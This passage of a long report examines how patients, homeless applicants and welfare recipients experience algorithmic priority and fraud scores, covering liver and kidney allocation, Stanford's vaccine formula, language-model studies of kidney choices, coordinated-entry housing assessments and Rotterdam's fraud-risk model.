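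Meredith also complained about how officials dealt with her. In 2018, PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* had told people on the list to expect a letter about the new score. Meredith joined the list later and learned of the score by accident. Narayanan and colleagues, summarizing the *Financial Times* investigation, write that her liver doctors knew little about the score, that she had no way to appeal, and that health service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by a surgeon's research team and used it to work out how much her age mattered.

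Some of Meredith's trouble arose because NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the list, wrongly recorded her as low priority for her first six months, according to South Hams Today's *Young woman denied lifesaving transplant*. Her mother told the paper that the algorithm also disadvantages small women. This may be true, because the scheme considers only patients within 20 kilograms of the donor's weight. A patient in Meredith's position has good reason to judge her standing by how she was treated, but the accounts describe what officials did to her and don't record what she concluded.

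Seven patient groups collected longer statements for PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. Of the four patients, one had become too ill to work and said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another had secretly planned to end their life if their illness got any worse. A third was angry about having to go through such an illness at 40. None of the four describes the score as a verdict on them. The groups asked for quality of life to count, which would raise the priority of someone who is in misery but unlikely to die soon. Disabled people had objected to the use of quality of life in ventilator triage because a poor one would have lowered a patient's priority.

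All four of those patients had received transplants, as had McFadyen. Getting help can also leave a person feeling judged, or at least indebted. The first patient said that being given a liver left them with a "pervasive feeling" of having to catch up or give something back, so they took on too much and burned out.

One of the four patients had a main symptom of itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible. The scheme puts such cases on a separate list, ordered by waiting time instead of benefit. For each liver, the computer picks a list at random, with a 90% chance of picking the scored list and a 10% chance of picking the separate one. The patient knew that being on the separate list meant a longer wait.

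### How the liver service replied

Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the service had to stop patients dying on the list and to "transplant those who are most in need". She was defending ranking by need, which is close to what the score does but is not what the policy describes. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change favoring one group would disadvantage another.

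Deaths on the list fell in the scheme's first two years, but the longer record in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* is more mixed. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic makes those years hard to compare.

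The service has changed the formula twice. The first version predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. The error was hard to spot because the developers had fitted separate models to the two groups. For three years, people with cancer rarely got livers through the score. An update in October 2022 was meant to fix this. In May 2023 the service also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was already in the hospital. Neither change addressed age, and the policy that took effect in October 2025 still lists it as a factor.

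A formal review recommended going further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft from September 2025, endorses proposals for a score based on need, a ban on using age as an unadjusted factor, a calculator that shows people their priority, and an appeals process. The charity said that patients felt "huge anxiety and frustration" because they could neither understand nor question their priority. It also complained that changes agreed earlier had gone more than five years without being implemented. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that the review was complete by December 2025 and had passed to an implementation team.

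PSC Support wants livers from donors whose hearts have stopped to keep going to the nearest transplant center, where doctors choose the patient, until the new system has been shown to work. The charity says this arrangement has been a lifeline for people whom the score disadvantages. Some disabled people feared doctors' discretion in 2020, but these patients have found that it helps them.

### The race adjustment on the US kidney list

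On the American kidney list, patients earn a point for each year of waiting. Those not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time only when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, where 90 or more is normal. Laboratories estimate kidney function from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product.

For years most laboratories also adjusted for race. A formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for patients recorded as Black, because Black participants in the research behind it had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same level of kidney function. Under this formula, a white patient with an estimate of 19 can start accruing waiting time, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with identical blood tests can't, because the adjustment raises their estimate to 22, above the threshold of 20. Their unadjusted estimate has to fall to about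 17.3 before they qualify. If they lose two points of kidney function a year, the adjustment delays the start of their waiting time by about 16 months.

In 2022 the national transplant network told hospitals to stop using race-adjusted formulas for the kidney waiting list. In January 2023 it also began requiring every kidney program to search its records within a year for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the adjustment, and to correct the dates used to calculate their waiting time. Programs had to write to patients about the change and tell Black candidates whether they were owed time. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained waiting time, two years on average, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Because the list is a queue, candidates who gained no time could fall behind people they had been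 ahead of.

One of the letters went to Jazmin Evans of Philadelphia. It said that she should have joined the list in 2015, not 2019, and that a test that treated Black patients differently had caused the delay. She told the Associated Press that she read it over and over, wondering how this could have happened. She posted a video about it to alert other patients.

A patient who gets a letter like this can rule out her own conduct as the reason for the delay, because the fault was in the formula. She also learns that her race had counted against her, which she may well not have known. She could take that as contempt, as carelessness or as bad science that doctors were slow to give up. Evans's published remarks show shock at the delay. She is one person out of thousands, but her case shows that a patient can have no idea why she is waiting.

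David Robinson, a researcher who studied how the kidney list was designed, told Stanford HAI that people are "judged by these algorithm-based systems" and often can't understand or influence them. The word "judged" is his own and did not come from a patient. Robinson also told Marketplace that patients, their families and organ donors get a say in how the list works. Their involvement did not keep the race adjustment out, perhaps because the adjustment was in a laboratory formula that fed into the list and not in the ranking rules.

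### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital system used a formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID vaccine. Those chosen included some senior doctors who had been working from home but only 7 of the more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who do much of the bedside work.

*MIT Technology Review* published a slide of the formula. Staff earned points for age, with a bonus for being over 65 or under 25. They also earned points for how common infection was in their job and department, and for their job's share of all the COVID tests at the hospital. The remaining points came from state guidelines. Outside experts could not work out from the slide how two of the infection measures differed, so nobody can use it to recompute the real scores. This example uses Stanford's factors with invented points.

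| | Resident, 29 | Senior doctor at home, 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Age bonus | 0 | 0.5 |
| Infections in the job | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Infections in the department | 0 | 0.4 |
| Share of tests | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State guidelines | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **2.6** |

The resident gets no department points because residents rotate and have no fixed department. Giving them 0.6 for the ward where they currently work would raise the total to 2.1, which is still too low. Age was a sensible proxy for the risk of dying from COVID, and infections among colleagues were a rough proxy for the risk of catching it, but no factor recorded whether a person treated COVID patients.

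The residents wrote to the hospital's leaders and then protested in the building. They complained that they were first into patients' rooms but last in line for protection. Their letter said leaders had learned of the problem before the list came out and decided not to fix it. That accusation is a fairly clear judgment by treatment, since it concerns how little the hospital seemed to care about them rather than what the formula counted. A manager told the protesters that the algorithm hadn't worked properly. Leaders apologized and promised the residents vaccines soon.

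Of the three groups, the residents come closest to reading their ranking as a message about their standing. The group-value model would predict this, because careless treatment hurts more when it comes from one's own group, and the ranking came from the residents' own institution. They could also see who had been placed ahead of them. A resident might know which professor had been at home since March, whereas a liver patient doesn't know who got the last liver. But the residents were also protesting a real risk of infection, and people can be furious about that without feeling that anyone has judged their worth.

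### Asking the public, and language models, to choose

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Sometimes several arrangements produce the same number of transplants. For instance, one patient with blood type A may have a type B donor, while two patients with type B each have a type A donor. Only one of the two type B patients can swap, and a computer has to choose which one.

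Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) based the tie-breaking weights in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* on public opinion. They asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should count. Age came up 80 times, though the question had used it as an example. Behavior that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 times, general health 44 times, and having dependents 18 times. Then 289 other people chose between pairs of invented patients. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other serious illness won 94% of comparisons. A 70-year-old with the same habits and health won 56%. A 30-year-old who had been a heavy drinker and had skin cancer in remission won 43.5%.

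In simulations, the weights made a large difference to patients with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues presented the method as a proof of concept and said real use would need to involve doctors, policymakers and patients. If an exchange adopted such weights, a heavy drinker who lost a tie would have reason to think that strangers had marked them down for drinking, although some of those strangers may only have been thinking about how long the kidney would last.

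Researchers have since given language models similar choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented each model with 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, daily drinks and number of dependents, and repeated the set 60 times. Like most people, the models favored younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed from people in how they treated dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but their choices no longer matched people's when age or drinking also differed.

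The models' answers also varied far less than people's. People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. Part of this gap arises because asking one model the same question 60 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling a crowd. But when Dickerson and colleagues also offered the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely chose it, while people did so more often. Further training on a small number of human decisions (fine-tuning) made the models express indecision more often, though their pattern of uncertainty still didn't match people's.

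In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, 7 of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each kidney scenario, one patient had no history of harmful behavior and the other had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. On a five-point scale of how responsible the second patient was for the behavior, the models' ratings averaged 4.43 and people's averaged 4.42. When asked who should get the kidney, most people chose the patient who was less to blame, but the models' answers mostly favored deciding at random and described allocating by behavior as unfair. Extended reasoning, if anything, made random choices more common.

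The models in one study rarely flipped a coin, while those in the other usually did. The later study included different models, and its questions about blame may have made the fairness issue hard to miss. Choosing at random on principle also differs from being undecided. A hospital would take a considerable risk if it relied on either result to predict how the next model would respond to a slightly different prompt.

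These studies do not measure how patients react. The people in them were choosing between strangers, and the outcomes did not affect the models. Someone with alcohol-related kidney disease might find a coin flip kinder than a ranking that counts past drinking, or might take the coin flip as a sign that nobody had looked at their case. Only asking people on the list would show which.

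## Vulnerability scores for homeless people seeking housing

In much of the United States, homeless people who want a subsidized apartment must first answer questions about the worst things that have happened to them. Their answers determine a score, and the people with the highest scores go first. Several hundred people who have gone through this, including many who scored too low, have described it to researchers and reporters, so there is far more direct evidence here than in the hospital cases. But none of it comes from a representative sample, and advocates or the agencies collected much of it.

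### How coordinated entry works

Coordinated entry is the local process that matches homeless people with housing. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires it from areas that take its homelessness grants. San Francisco received more than $29 million a year from these grants, according to the San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing's *SF CE Evaluation Report* (2022). Staff assess everyone in a standard way, and priority goes to the people least likely to get out of homelessness on their own. Under older arrangements, providers often housed whoever applied first or used housing to reward good behavior, and they could turn away people who had a serious mental illness or had spent long periods on the street.

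Many areas chose a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. More than a quarter of the roughly 400 local networks reported using it, according to *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a study by researchers in Los Angeles. An interviewer reads 35 questions about health, housing history, money, violence and drug use. One of the blunter questions asks whether the person does "risky" things, such as exchanging sex for money, running drugs or sharing a needle. In many places, a score of 8 or more led to permanent supportive housing, a long-term subsidized apartment with support services. People who scored below 8 got a temporary rent subsidy or nothing.

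OrgCode, the consultancy behind the VI-SPDAT, told communities in December 2020 to phase it out. The CESTTRR researchers built a 19-question replacement. Suppose Carla, who is 44 and lives in a tent, first answers its questions with a stranger in a busy office. She hides that she attempted suicide last winter and that a man forces her to do things she doesn't want to do. A month later the police hold her for two days. Afterward she answers the questions again with a case manager she trusts.

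| | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps outside | 1 | 1 |
| Over three months since she had stable housing | 3 | 3 |
| Unsheltered at least twice in three years | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency room or ambulance in the past six months | 1 | 1 |
| Over 24 hours in police custody in the past six months | 0 | 5 |
| Threatened or tried to harm herself or others in the past year | 0 | 1 |
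| An eviction that makes renting harder | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody thinks she owes them money | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody forced or tricked her in the past year | 0 | 1 |
| A breakup contributed to her homelessness | 1 | 1 |
| Poor health makes living alone difficult | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **17** |

The CESTTRR team recommended giving priority for supportive housing to people who score 17 points or more, about 5% of those assessed in the past. Carla reaches that threshold on her second assessment. She gains seven points, five from the arrest and two from answering truthfully.

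### Scoring higher for a harder life

Unlike someone applying for a job or a loan, who tries to look capable, Carla needs to look as badly off as she really is, and any sign that she is coping will count against her. A recent detention by the police is worth more points than anything else on the form, although under the deservingness heuristic an arrest should hurt her chances. It is worth so much because people who have recently been detained are more likely to end up in jail or a hospital, or to die. Someone with no recent detention would need 17 of the other 21 available points.

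Officially, a low score is fairly good news, because it means the person has a better chance than others of managing without the apartment. But the applicant hears it minutes after describing an assault or a suicide attempt, and it can easily sound as though the agency doesn't believe them or doesn't think what happened was bad enough. This is an odd judgment by criterion, because the applicant infers that the agency has judged their suffering not serious enough, rather than that it thinks they are lazy or dishonest.

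The scores were too inaccurate to be given that much authority. The CESTTRR team compared VI-SPDAT scores from 2015 to 2018 with what happened to people over the next two years. When one person went on to suffer a serious setback, such as jail, a hospital stay, a psychiatric hold or death, and another didn't, the first person had the higher score about 54% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so a low score was very weak evidence that someone would be all right. The new tool raised the figure only to 60%. The VI-SPDAT also tended to give Black and Latino clients lower scores than white clients, even when they were more likely to come to harm.

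People who expect the interviewer to judge them may also lower their own scores by withholding information. In San Francisco, an applicant who refuses to answer a question gets no points for it. One single adult there told advocates that the questions were embarrassing, that people might think honest answers would "penalize them, rather than help them", and that they had described their own situation only "in a very general way". Courtney Cronley, a social work professor, told reporters that Black mothers in particular may also fear losing their children if they mention drugs, sex work or mental illness.

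### San Francisco's moving cut-off

San Francisco wrote its own questions instead of using the VI-SPDAT. In 2022 the San Francisco Public Press and ProPublica obtained the questions and their point values, which the city had never published. There were 16 core questions. Someone who had been homeless for more than 15 years got 12 more points than someone homeless for one to two years, and someone homeless for less than a year got none. Applicants aged 18 to 24 got 12 points if they faced violence where they were staying, and another 12 if they had traded sex for a place to stay. Interviewers also asked older adults both questions, but gave them no points for a yes. The city said it asked them for "data gathering".

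Adults needed 118 points for permanent supportive housing at that time, and about a third of the people assessed had enough. The city sets the cut-off by estimating how many homes will become available. The cut-off for families has gone up and down several times. The table follows a family with 60 points, using ProPublica's figures and later ones from the San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing's *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (2026). It leaves out a separate program for families on welfare.

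| | Lowest score for housing help | Family with 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 40 | Qualifies |
| July 2022 | 80 | Doesn't qualify |
| October 2022 | 50 | Qualifies for a temporary subsidy |
| February 2026 | 90 | Doesn't qualify |

The family could have given the same answers on all four dates. A parent who was told "you don't qualify" in July 2022 learned something about the city's supply of apartments but almost nothing about how badly off the family was.

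The ranges that took effect on January 28, 2026, required 123 points for most adults, and the city expected 10% to 20% of those assessed to reach that. Veterans needed only 90, because the city has proportionally more housing for them. People aged 18 to 24 could get permanent supportive housing with 123 points or more. The city expected to have more temporary subsidies for young people, so it offered those to anyone in this age group with 90 points or fewer. A 20-year-old with 100 points qualified for neither program.

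### What San Franciscans made of their scores

Tabitha Davis was 23 when she applied for housing. She had just lost twins in childbirth and, as a result, her place in a housing program for families. A caseworker she had never met asked whether she had experienced sexual assault while homeless and whether she had exchanged sex for a place to stay. None of the questions gave her points for losing the twins. Her score was too low to get housing, and she told ProPublica that the result "made me feel invalid in my own experience."

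Davis also objected to the criterion itself, saying that what she had been through on the streets "shouldn't pertain to whether or not I deserve housing". She pointed out that a woman who had not been raped could miss out on a home, stay on the street, get raped there and then qualify. Davis heard the questions as a test of whether she deserved housing and thought it used the wrong criterion, though the city would say that its points measure only vulnerability.

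Other people felt that the system punished them for behaving well. The city hired the consultancy Homebase to survey people who had been through coordinated entry, and 215 replied. The *San Francisco Coordinated Entry System Evaluation* (2022) warns that they don't represent the city's homeless population, but many said they had been told they were not homeless enough. One wrote that staff had refused to help because friends still offered a couch and "I am not strung out on heroin". Another, who eventually got housing, described "an honest person" who was repeatedly passed over while the system favored people with addictions. These respondents thought that staying sober and keeping friends should have helped them, or at least not hurt.

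It is hard to say how common such feelings were. The survey ended by inviting comments on trying to find housing. Homebase sorted them into 19 from people who were satisfied, 18 about the lack of housing or its quality, and 16 about how long or stressful the process was. Only 8 complained of poor treatment, and 5 said the prioritization wasn't working. Respondents who already had housing were generally happier with the process, so some of the anger was probably about the result.

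The Coalition on Homelessness, the city's largest advocacy group for homeless people, found a similar pattern in *A New Coordinated Entry* (2022). The group held 14 listening sessions with 82 people, of whom 45 spoke for a family, 17 were young and 20 were single adults. The most common complaint, from 34 people, was that the help offered didn't suit them. Another 25 found the process confusing or bureaucratic. Fourteen called the assessment uncomfortable, 4 called it comfortable, and 12 thought the system was unfair. One young person said, "My score isn't high enough even though I was vulnerable."

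Neither study asked people whether they felt judged, so the low counts don't prove that few did. They do suggest that most people talk about apartments and paperwork when they can talk about anything. The Coalition also campaigns against scoring, which might have encouraged complaints about it, but those complaints were still a minority.

Some applicants found answering the questions worse than getting the score. In *Keeping Score*, an essay for the Coalition's newspaper, CJ Ross describes finding the criteria online in 2016 and choosing to sleep on the street rather than be assessed. In 2022 an outreach team did the assessment in front of a Walgreens. It took seven minutes, and Ross found it more traumatic than six years of sleeping in doorways. Ross scored one point too low for permanent supportive housing and stayed in the shelter system until an advocate mentioned that staff could review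 the case. The review required Ross to spend an hour going over past traumas again, and it added three points, which was enough to qualify.

Ross was right about the first score, but could not have requested a review alone under the 2026 rules, which allow only a case manager, clinician or provider to do so. Ross does not describe the missing point as a judgment of personal worth, and is more bitter about watching people who "knew the right things to say" get housing first. Someone who thinks others score higher because they are better at answering the questions can explain a low score without taking it as a judgment of their own worth.

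Maria Zavala arrived from Honduras in 2023 with her husband and three children, and the family spent two years in cars, closets, shelters and hotels. When her seven-year-old daughter became seriously ill and needed several operations, Zavala handed in letters from the hospital, as staff had advised, but the family's score went down. She told The Frisc, a local news site, that "the blessed computer didn't have feelings or a heart," and said the interviewers asked about the parents' health but never the children's. Her complaint was that the process couldn't take into account the most important fact about the family, her daughter's illness. She doesn't seem to have thought that anyone had judged them unworthy. The family now lives in an apartment it got through a separate affordable housing lottery.

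Luis Reyes, who had been homeless for 10 of his 30 years in the city, recalled an interviewer asking whether he was incapacitated or elderly or had AIDS. He said no to each question, learned that he didn't qualify, and decided not to take the assessment again. A person who gives up like this can disappear from the waiting list while still needing housing just as much.

### The unfinished overhaul

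San Francisco began reviewing its system in late 2021. In January 2023, a working group of officials, service providers and people who had been homeless recommended getting rid of scores and priorities and putting everyone who came for help on the housing list. The city has not done that, but it has written a bill of rights for applicants, set training standards and opened more places to apply.

In March 2025, it also stopped asking adults aged 25 and over whether they had traded sex for a place to stay (question 15; Local Homeless Coordinating Board, 2026). People had been answering the question for seven years, but their answers added no points to their scores.

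The larger revision is late. The city hired the Centre for Social Data Analytics in 2025 to cut the number of questions, use records the government already holds, measure medical problems better and test for bias. The work was still under way in June 2026. *Coordinated Entry (CE) Recommendations Timeline*, a set of slides from that summer, called for the city to present either the new questions or a new plan at the board's November meeting. The median wait for adults in line for permanent supportive housing rose from 91 days in February to 126 in June.

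### Allegheny County's model without questions

Using existing records would spare people like Davis and Ross the interview, and one county has already tried it. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) don't name the county in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, but they live there and work at universities in Pittsburgh, so it is almost certainly Allegheny County. Officials there had worried that their old questionnaire forced people to relive traumas and produced inaccurate answers.

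Now a county worker checks that the applicant is eligible and runs a statistical model. The model pulls the person's records from the county's data warehouse and predicts how likely three things are if the person stays homeless for the next year: more than four emergency room visits, at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, and at least one jail booking. It gives a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores go on the lists for more intensive help. If the county has less than 90 days of data on someone, or the worker thinks the score is wrong, the worker can use a questionnaire instead. The county can house fewer than half of the people who need housing.

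Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people about the model: 4 county workers, 5 nonprofit staff and 12 people who were or had been homeless. They used comic strips to explain each design choice, asked participants what they would do, and then revealed what the county had done. This helped people with no technical training criticize the model in detail. But applicants don't normally get such an explanation, so the interviews can't show how someone would interpret a score of 3 without one.

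Some participants rejected the idea of ranking people. One, who was homeless at the time, asked what more the county had to hear before it would see them as "important enough to live somewhere". This participant clearly took the priority system as a verdict on their worth. They also objected to having to qualify for a home at all, which a better formula wouldn't have changed.

Others accepted that the county had to choose but disliked what it had chosen to predict. A man who used to be homeless thought the model favored people "causing problems for others in society" over people who were suffering quietly. A nonprofit worker said that emergency rooms, psychiatric beds and jail cells all cost public institutions money, and that the county might be measuring this expense instead of harm to people, but admitted that these might still be the best proxies available. Both criticisms are partly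 fair. A psychiatric admission is terrible for the patient as well as expensive for Medicaid, but all three predictions may miss a woman whose boyfriend beats her every week.

The proxies can also miss people who avoid institutions because of how staff have treated them. The same man said he went to a hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times, believing that they were "judging me" on his record and expected him to have drugs. A woman said that doctors had missed her cancer because they thought she was after free opioids. People with experiences like these may stop seeking care, and then they will look healthier in the county's records than they are. As one county worker put it, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". A doctor's or guard's suspicion can therefore lower a person's score even if nobody in the housing office thinks badly of them.

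Kuo and colleagues found that the county workers who have to deliver the scores often couldn't explain them. One worker said that managers discouraged questions about how the model worked. This worker had to tell people when their scores were too low for any program, and said that "we're both helpless in that situation". One of this worker's clients, who had schizophrenia and had spent two years in abandoned houses, scored 3. Workers could ask the county to make an exception, or switch to the questionnaire, but they felt pressure not to.

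An applicant who asks "why only a 3?" and gets no explanation could easily conclude that the worker doesn't care, when the worker doesn't know either. After the interviews, one worker planned to be more open with people about their scores. One woman who had been homeless said she would send the county up-to-date medical documents, now that she knew her records counted.

### Rewriting the questions in Los Angeles

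The CESTTRR researchers kept the interview and tried to make it less painful. They recruited an advisory board of about 20 people, nearly three-quarters of whom had been homeless. Many members also worked in homelessness services.

The researchers' statistical model needed only 9 of the VI-SPDAT's 35 questions. Community members thought that 9 were too few to be credible and left out things that mattered, so the final version has 19. The extra questions made little difference to accuracy and were included partly because people wanted those topics on the form. This suggests that the board saw the questionnaire as a message to applicants as well as a measurement.

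Board members then rewrote the questions they found insensitive, confusing or likely to make people fear stigma, voted on the alternatives, and tried them out in role-plays. The old form asked whether drinking or drug use had led to "being kicked out" of an apartment or program, while the new one asks if the person feels that drinking or drugs may have created barriers to housing. A question about painkillers that people sell or don't take as prescribed now asks about medication that they sell to support themselves, and adds that a yes won't lead to punishment. The new form drops the question about risky behavior, which listed sex, drugs and needles. After the pilot, the board also added an introduction to the question about housing for people with HIV, explaining that "it is not meant to judge you or anyone else".

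People who had been homeless clearly expected others to hear judgment in the old wording. They knew the interviews from experience, so their expectation is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

In 2022 and 2023, 18 case managers tried the new version with 49 clients. Afterward, 98% of the clients said they had felt comfortable with the process, and all said the case manager had treated them with dignity and respect. Ninety percent thought the questions gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. Among those who remembered taking the VI-SPDAT, 55% preferred the new version. One case manager learned new things about two clients despite having worked with them for over a year.

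These results are encouraging for the interview but provide little evidence about the score. The clients already knew the agencies and received $60 each. No housing was at stake, so none of them had the experience of scoring a 10 and still not getting an apartment. The pilot also changed the wording, training, privacy and use of a familiar case manager together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the wording.

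If better interviews make people more willing to disclose abuse and addiction, the average score will rise even though their lives and the number of available apartments haven't changed. The CESTTRR team anticipated this rise. It also warned against treating people who score below 17 as ineligible, and left the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority and other local bodies to decide how to use the tool.

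### Is the score about the person or the shortage?

Cynthia Nagendra of San Francisco's homelessness department told ProPublica that "there has to be some prioritization, unfortunately", until there is housing for everyone. This is hard to dispute, since a lottery or a queue would also leave most people without a home, and a queue would favor those who were well enough to join it early. Service providers in the city, including some who dislike the current system, told Homebase that the previous system had shut out people with the greatest difficulties, who were disproportionately people of color.

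In an interview with The Frisc, Megan Rohrer, co-chair of the Local Homeless Coordinating Board and a critic of the questions, compared the ranking to an emergency room, where a patient with a bad cold has to wait if someone comes in missing a limb. The comparison doesn't fit people at the bottom of the list. The patient with the cold will probably see a doctor that night and would recover anyway, but only about 10% of people who start the process in San Francisco get housing through it. In 2022, an adult who scored too low had to wait six months before trying again.

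Critics say that scoring makes people appear to go without housing because of something about them, rather than because there is too little of it. Joe Wilson, who runs a community center in the Tenderloin, told ProPublica that the city fills housing according to capacity but calls it need. He mentioned an 86-year-old woman, homeless for 14 years, who had not reached 118 points. The Coalition on Homelessness argues that a cut-off hides how much housing the city lacks, because people who score below it are not counted as needing a home.

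The city's vocabulary supports the critics. Applicants above the cut-off have "Housing Referral Status". Everyone else has "Problem Solving Status" and might be offered a bus ticket, family mediation or help with a deposit. The city describes both as paths to permanent housing, but the Coalition calculated from official figures that problem solving worked for only 5.4% of people. The "Problem Solving" label suggests that applicants have a problem they could solve with a little advice, when the problem for most of them is that there is no apartment.

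The Coalition would replace the score with an assessment of what kind of housing each person needs. A woman who needs a supported apartment would hear that she needs one even if none was free, and the city would have to count her as someone it had failed to house. This would remove much of the insult, but people would still be ranked, and the Coalition doesn't claim otherwise. For supportive apartments that have stood empty for a month, it wants community organizations to choose the neediest people for a third of them and the rest to go first come, first served. The first method brings back the discretion that coordinated entry was meant to limit, and the second favors people who can get to the front of a line.

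The housing shortage only partly explains the wait. In early 2022, more than 800 of San Francisco's supportive apartments stood empty while 1,633 people who had scored high enough for housing were waiting to move in, at least 400 of them for over a year.

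## Fraud risk scores for people on benefits

Benefit offices also rank people, but there a high score leads to a fraud investigation rather than housing. Drug problems and a lack of money can move a homeless person up the list for housing, while in Rotterdam the same problems made people on welfare more likely to be investigated for fraud.

Unlike homeless applicants, who often find out how they scored, people on benefits rarely learned their scores, and few knew that anyone was scoring them. They mostly talk about the letter, interviewer or bill they saw. The evidence comes mainly from people who described their investigations to journalists or a parliamentary inquiry, and some of them were investigated for reasons other than their score.

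Agencies reply that they use the score only to decide whose benefits to check first, not to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. That distinction is clear in principle, but people who got the letters often couldn't see it.

### How Rotterdam scored people on welfare

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a crude scorecard for two decades that counted things like driving a taxi or living in a poor neighborhood. Rotterdam, which pays welfare to about 30,000 people, switched to a statistical model in 2017. The consulting firm Accenture built it, and the city took over its development a year later.

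Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent two years getting access to the model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city handed over the model and accidentally left real training data in the code behind some charts. This let the reporters run the model and see what changed a person's score.

The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, family, address and command of Dutch. Fifty-four of these were caseworkers' opinions, such as those about a client's appearance. The model learned from 12,707 past investigations, about half of which had found a violation. It built 500 decision trees from them, each a chain of up to nine yes-or-no questions ending in a number. Each tree corrected errors left by the ones before it, and together they gave a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone from lowest to highest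 score. The top tenth, roughly everyone above place 27,000, could expect a check, and the city investigated about 1,000 of them a year.

WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) compares a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam with Sara, an invented single mother who quit her job to look after her sick son. The reporters changed the man's record step by step until it matched Sara's. A person who is ranked higher looks more suspicious.

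| Change to the record | Places moved | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | | 16,815 |
| Make him a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Add two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Add the end of a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Add trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara stays just below the line until the last step, when trouble paying her bills takes her over it. Such trouble is a common reason for being on welfare, and nothing in the table is misconduct. A second invented claimant, Yusef, also ends up at about 28,700. He is an Iraqi migrant who speaks little Dutch, shares a flat in a migrant neighborhood and has a caseworker who doubts he will find a job.

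If Sara saw this table, she could reasonably conclude that the city distrusted single mothers. But some of the past investigations began with anonymous tips, and others with themed checks on a particular group, so the model may have learned whom the city used to investigate as much as who broke the rules. The data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet being young raised scores more than anything else.

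The model registered only whether a caseworker's comment box contained anything, so "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows desire to achieve results". A client who found the negative comment in her file would probably blame it for her score. She would be right that her caseworker thought poorly of her, but the comment's wording did not affect the score.

The label "fraud" in the training data was also misleading, because it covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Rotterdam itself says many violations arise because people must immediately report small changes in their finances or living situation, through a process many don't understand. A high score therefore predicted that something was wrong with a person's benefits, but not whether the person had been dishonest.

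Even that prediction was weak. When Rotterdam checked people at random, it found some kind of violation in about 21% of cases. The city's own evaluation rated the model 50% better than random selection. If that means the model found 50% more violations, about 32% of the people it picked would have had one, and the other two-thirds would have done nothing wrong. This is somewhat better than the "essentially random guessing" one expert reviewer saw in the results, but it is a poor reason to suspect any particular person.

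### Was a check in Rotterdam an accusation?

Rotterdam says the model never accused anybody. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, the city used the score only to invite people to an interview. A trained employee then decided whether the benefits were correct, in the same way however the city had picked the person. The city also told the reporters that early checks help recipients, because an overpayment gets harder to repay the longer it goes on.

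This is a fair description of what the formula did, except on age. According to the register entry, the model did not use age, but Braun and colleagues report that the city's internal evaluations ranked it as by far the most important input. The city's account is less accurate about what came after the formula, which is the part people experienced.

*This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a WIRED investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes a man whom reporters call Oran, who got a letter in February 2018 telling him that he was under investigation for welfare fraud. The city asked him to document a monthly loan he had been receiving from a relative. He did, but the city pursued the case anyway and said it would withhold €6,000 from his benefits. He cleared his name and got the money back in June 2021, after two court appeals. He said that during the investigation he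 could not focus on anything else and thought a lot about suicide.

That letter was accusatory, but Oran would have received it even if Rotterdam had never bought a model. When he finally got his file, it showed that he had been picked for a themed check on single men, not because of his score, although his score was also in the top 15%. He said of the score itself, "That's not reality, that's not me", which sounds more like a complaint that it was wrong about him than that it had insulted him.

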